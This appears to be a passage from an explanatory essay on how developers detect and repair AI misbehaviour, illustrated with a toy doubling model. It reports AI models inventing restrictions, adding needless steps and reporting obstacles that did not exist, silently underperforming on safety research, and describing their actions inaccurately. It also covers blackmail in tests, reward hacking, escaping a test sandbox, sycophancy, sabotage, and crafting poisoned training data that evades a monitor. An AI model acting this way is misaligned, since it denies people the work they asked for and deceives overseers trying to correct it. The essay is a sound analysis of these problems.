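The answer for 3 is now much closer to the customer's reading. Every other answer has also risen by 18 per cent, because all the answers depend on the same w. The answer for 10, which nobody complained about, now misses by 2.94 instead of 0.6. The loss on the two original examples has risen from 0.016 to 0.329, so a programmer who rechecked them would notice the damage. Training on all three examples together reduces the damage but doesn't remove it. The best w is then 30.7 ÷ 14, or about 2.19, and the answer for 10 is 21.9.

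In a network with billions of parameters, retraining can change one answer with much less effect on the rest. But the network's tasks still share parameters, and nobody can tell from the weights which other answers will change. Developers find out by testing, and their tests cover only the questions they thought to ask.

They do have one exact repair. If the programmer saved the value 1.94 before the last step, reloading it restores every old answer exactly, but also undoes whatever the step improved.

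### When the score and the goal come apart

The customer's reading was wrong, since twice 3 is 6. The extra step improved the score but made the model worse at doubling. The score was a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal, and a programmer who doesn't know the rule has no better target.

Language models learn much of their behaviour from proxies of this kind. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual method, reinforcement learning. Developers have a model write replies to a prompt, rate each reply with several reward signals, and adjust the weights so that highly rated replies become more likely. The signals stand for such things as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. OpenAI says that choosing the signals is difficult and that each has its quirks.

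Reward hacking is when a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not want. Suppose the reward for a doubling program is the number of tests it passes. Testing the inputs 0, 2 and 3 would catch x × x, but the program 2x + x(x − 2)(x − 3) passes all three tests and returns 4 instead of 2 for an input of 1. If the inputs are unlimited, some wrong program will pass any finite list of tests. A weak learner may never find one, but a stronger learner searches more widely and is more likely to, so improving the learner without improving the tests can make the results worse.

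In June 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's model o3 had cheated in about 30 per cent of its runs on a set of AI research tasks. When asked to make a program faster, for example, it sometimes tampered with the timing. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test while trying to complete it and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

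Written prohibitions, like tests, can miss cases. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes* (2026) describes how Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make and run examples of interaction with web pages. The model found a page about an unsolved murder, filled in the form with an invented tip and sent it to the police. Anthropic's instructions prohibited several sensitive actions but did not mention submitting forms. The message went to spam, and the investigators never saw it.

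### A flattering update that passed its tests

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines such sycophancy as exploiting the quirks of the people who judge the answers instead of improving the answers.

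The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Let f be the amount of flattery in a reply. The main signal penalises it by f², the users' ratings reward it by f, and k is the share of the total score that comes from the ratings:

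score = (1 − k) × (−f²) + k × f

The score is highest at f = k ÷ (2 × (1 − k)). When k is zero, the best reply contains no flattery. The best f is 0.125 when k is 0.2, and 0.5 when k is 0.5. Training therefore pushes the model towards more flattery as the ratings gain weight, even though neither signal changes.

OpenAI had tested the update in three main ways. Its standard sets of test questions generally gave good results, but none of them measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI decided that this impression alone was not enough to delay the release, and later called that the wrong decision.

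The trial with users was weaker evidence than it looked, because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model on ratings of the same kind. Although the users in the trial were new, a bias in such ratings could affect both the training and the trial. Similarly, a programmer who checked the doubling model against more readings from a gauge that reads high would find nothing wrong.

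On Sunday 27 April OpenAI added written instructions that reduced the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. It did not have to find out which weights were responsible. The programmer and blogger Willison compared OpenAI's account to a good report on a service outage, though such reports usually name a definite cause and OpenAI gave an "early assessment" that certain changes "may have played a part". OpenAI also changed its rules so that poor behaviour can block a release even when the numbers look good, and it added tests for sycophancy.

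Those tests have not eliminated sycophancy across the industry. Willison quotes figures that Anthropic reported in 2026, which show that Claude was sycophantic in 38 per cent of conversations about spirituality and 25 per cent of those about relationships.

### One bad habit that spread

In February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported a more surprising effect of retraining. They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples, in each of which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. They then asked the model ordinary questions, such as what it would like to do if it ruled the world. On eight selected questions it gave harmful or hostile answers about a fifth of the time, including that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. The rate was much lower on a broader set of questions.

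Training on secure code did not have the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had requested it for a computer security class. So the insecure code alone was not enough, and the effect seems to depend on what the code implied about the assistant that wrote it.

The doubling model gives a rough idea of why a narrow lesson might spread. It has only one weight, so it can produce 7 for an input of 3 only by raising every other answer. A large network could in principle learn to write insecure code and nothing more, but making the assistant malicious in general may take a smaller change to its weights, and would also produce insecure code. Evans told the 80,000 Hours podcast that such a model sometimes wrote of taking on a "bad boy persona", and that researchers can find something like a knob inside a model that makes it more or less evil. This makes the explanation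 plausible, but nobody can yet predict from a set of training examples how far their effects will spread.

Anthropic found the same kind of spread from reward hacking. A model that learned to cheat on coding tasks during training also misbehaved in other ways. When it worked on real safety research code, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of attempts. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting cut the wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90 per cent, although the model went on cheating. This fits the result for the computer security class.

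Such repairs can look more complete than they are. OpenAI's researchers reported in 2025 that a few hundred good examples were enough to undo the effect of training on insecure code. In later experiments, several treatments of this kind removed the misbehaviour on the standard questions, but it returned when a prompt resembled the bad training examples.

The spread of trained behaviour to other areas can also be useful. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained a model on realistic situations that called for beneficial traits. Its behaviour improved on dozens of benchmarks, including some in areas the training had not covered. Developers do not expect a change to one part of a hand-written program to improve the rest.

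### Examples that pass inspection one by one

If bad examples can make a model misbehave, developers can try to screen them out before training. Anthropic tested one such screen in October 2026. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) instructed a Claude model to write training data that would pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses but still make a small research model misbehave. Claude could practise against the monitor, and it succeeded after enough attempts.

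According to Infobae's *Anthropic logró que Claude escribiera textos "inocentes" sobre apicultura y lucha libre* (2026), each data set had up to 5,000 examples, and Anthropic rejected a set if the monitor flagged more than a tenth of the examples or more than 100 in total, which is 2 per cent of a full set. The researchers then tested whether the retrained model would sabotage a monitoring system, blame a colleague, try to preserve itself or put faults in a program. The most effective sets caused broader misbehaviour than the examples known from earlier studies, and the monitor flagged very few of their examples.

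A small numerical example shows the monitor's difficulty. Suppose a filter for the doubling task accepts any reading within 0.3 of the true answer. The examples (1, 2.1), (2, 4.2) and (3, 6.3) all pass, but a model trained on them learns exactly w = 2.1, so an input of 1,000 gives 2,100 instead of 2,000. The fault is that all three errors point the same way, which a filter cannot detect by checking one example at a time.

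The result overstates the danger from ordinary training data, because Claude had full access to the monitor, did not have to imitate real data, and was trying to beat only one of several defences. Nobody deployed the resulting models. Anthropic presents the work as a way to find gaps before somebody exploits them, and plans a more realistic version in which the harmful data are only a small part of the total.

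### A model that did less than it could

OpenAI reported on 4 November 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model had been doing poor work on some safety research without telling the researchers. The fullest account is *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Staff first noticed on 20 August that the model was adding needless preliminary steps, abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that did not exist. One project to evaluate sabotage by models made no progress for days, until the researcher switched to another model.

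To measure the effect, OpenAI built pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. Only the names, comments and documentation differed, so that one task looked like safety research and the other like work on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10 per cent of the items on a hidden scoring list for the safety versions and about 16 per cent for the others, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

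OpenAI then looked for runs that might explain the gap, using the reasoning that the model writes out as it works.

| Runs counted | Gap in items completed |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 points |
| Leaving out open refusals | 5 points |
| Also leaving out runs whose reasoning contains a decision to withhold help | 4.7 points |
| Also leaving out runs whose reasoning contains even a brief ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

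The last row suggests that ethical doubts had something to do with the poor work. It does not prove that they caused it, since the same awkward tasks might have produced both. However, the gap grew by half when OpenAI added an instruction to be careful, which also suggests that the doubts played a part.

The effect was smaller in records of everyday use by OpenAI's staff. Astra's reasoning contained an explicit decision to withhold help silently in 0.25 per cent of safety requests and 0.11 per cent of capabilities requests. The true rates of withholding may be higher, because most of the gap in the experiment came from runs where the reasoning contained no such decision.

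OpenAI looked for the cause in the training, where a programmer would have looked in the code, and found two possibilities. The gap had grown from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning, and in certain tests one automatic grader had rated silent underperformance above both open refusal and full completion. One set of training examples had also made models more likely to invent restrictions or to stop work on safety grounds. OpenAI could not establish that either was the cause.

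It also tried to remove the effect of the suspect examples by subtracting from the final weights the change they had produced, and the gap disappeared. This result isn't conclusive, because each training step depends on where the previous one ended, so subtracting an early change does not give the model that would have existed without it. The doubling model shows the difference. After the step on (3, 7), w is 2.294. Suppose the programmer then takes another step of the same size on the old example (2, 3.8), which moves w to 2.136. Subtracting the 0.354 that came from (3, 7) leaves 1.782, but w would be 1.924 if the programmer had never used (3, 7).

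*GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, quotes people who read the finding very differently. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon thought the model was merely uncomfortable with tasks such as training other models to misbehave. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluation company Apollo Research, likewise thought that safety research resembles the requests models learn to refuse, but not closely enough for them to refuse outright. Neel Nanda replied that a well-behaved model would simply say it did not want to help. OpenAI found no evidence of a strategy to hinder safety research, and the milder reading seems likelier, though researchers still had experiments fail without being told why.

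### What developers rely on in place of proof

Developers rely first on tests of behaviour, and they often begin a repair by building a new test. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built one that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond what it has permission to do. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. In an Anthropic test set in a simulated company, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive in 96 of 100 runs. Anthropic changed its training, and several later models had a blackmail rate of zero on the same test.

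If each later model had 100 runs, then by the 3/n rule a score of zero shows only that its failure rate is below about 3 per cent in situations like the test. Anthropic cautioned that a model's prior knowledge of the test could have affected the results. A model that can tell a test from ordinary use may also behave differently in each. Astra often recognises when it is being tested, and Transformer, a newsletter about AI, reports that Apollo Research therefore found its own tests of the model of limited use.

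Retraining to correct a model's behaviour is now partly automated. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy, while largely preserving general ability. The best methods significantly reduced the targeted failures. Anthropic warns that the retraining may have harmed abilities that nobody measured, and that nobody tested whether the gains survive further reinforcement learning, and both warnings would apply to the doubling model.

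Developers also release models in stages, so that faults appear while few people are affected. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out different protections for models in research, in use by staff and in public release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed during limited use by staff in ways earlier tests had missed. OpenAI withdrew access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

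Even the first stage needs a way to stop. On 20 September 2026 a model still in training gained limited internet access through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes, but OpenAI did not stop the run until about two and a half hours later. The company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that a central system can now cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

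OpenAI wants to combine this evidence in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that frontier reinforcement learning runs should not continue without structured safety documentation. It described full safety cases as an aspiration and conceded that making them as rigorous as those in aviation would be hard.

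Such an argument might rest on the four claims that Apollo Research is to assess at OpenAI, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists:

1. Training did not reward subversion, meaning covert work against the developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it while staff were using them.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

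The claims depend on one another. If the fourth is false, a clean record of staff use does little to support the third. The grader that favoured silent underperformance in Astra's training is the kind of evidence that would count against the first. A proof checker can't settle whether such an argument holds, so people have to judge how strong each piece of evidence is.

That is a reason to want judges from outside the company. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but it may not ask them to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Critics thought the access was too narrow. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney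 Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale as saying that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

Earlier reviews drew on even less evidence. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but asked for only minor changes, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

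### A release that a test stopped

In late September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved in some areas but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting what it had done. In tests, it sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, or described its actions inaccurately.

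The model had also become less "lazy", OpenAI's word for giving up when a task gets hard. Jain said it was difficult to balance pushing through obstacles with staying within limits. Shared parameters are a plausible reason, because training that rewards a model for not giving up may also teach it to treat a missing permission as an obstacle to push through. But OpenAI had not found the cause and planned to look for it.

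The decision shows that a behavioural test can stop a commercially valuable product. OpenAI did not stop GPT-4o in 2025, when the only warning was the testers' unease. OpenAI's safety report on the next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found it similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. However, it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports and showed more signs of recognising tests.

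### The dispute over whether this is enough

OpenAI argues that people learn about failures by using models carefully, and that each failure leads to better tests. The company said its experience with the long-running model had reinforced the value of releasing in stages. Dean Ball of OpenAI argued for "careful measurement and monitoring" and openness, and against both alarm and complacency. The fall from 48 per cent to zero supports this view, as does the speed of the GPT-4o repair, which began within days of the release.

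The blogger thezvi replies in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* that developers can use repeated release to find the underlying problem, but that if they only patch one symptom after another they are "sitting on a time bomb". The events of 2026 give this some support. OpenAI got a model to stay within its authority on one test, then found that it was quietly doing less work. Its successor was worse at staying within its authority. Passing the old tests was a poor guide to what would go wrong next, but the later models were also attempting harder tasks, so these events do not prove that each repair caused the next fault.

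According to Qureshi's summary of an interview with him, Owain Evans considers present chatbots a success for existing methods but thinks that higher-stakes decisions require much greater reliability. In one of his examples, Claude gave a lower probability that the AI investment bubble would burst when the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but not when the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. Each estimate looks reasonable by itself, so only someone who compares many answers would notice the bias.

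People at the laboratories also disagree. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he said that the companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" and that their culture mattered more than particular rules. In November Axios reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic doubted whether their strongest internal models could ever be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing critic of the laboratories, took the Astra report as a sign that "you have no idea what's going on in there".

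Much of the disagreement is about how harmful a failure would be. Anyone who used the flattering GPT-4o could notice the fault, and OpenAI could restore the previous version. Releasing a model and fixing faults as they appear works fairly well in such cases. It works badly when the model's own reports hide the fault, and not at all when the first failure does irreversible harm.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before a model passes each limit. The two argued that people could lose control of even a system with the right aims if they could no longer understand what it was doing. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

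They would define the limits partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss per token, so a model with a loss of 2 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 7.4 equally likely tokens. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore keep a model within the limit and still make it far more capable.
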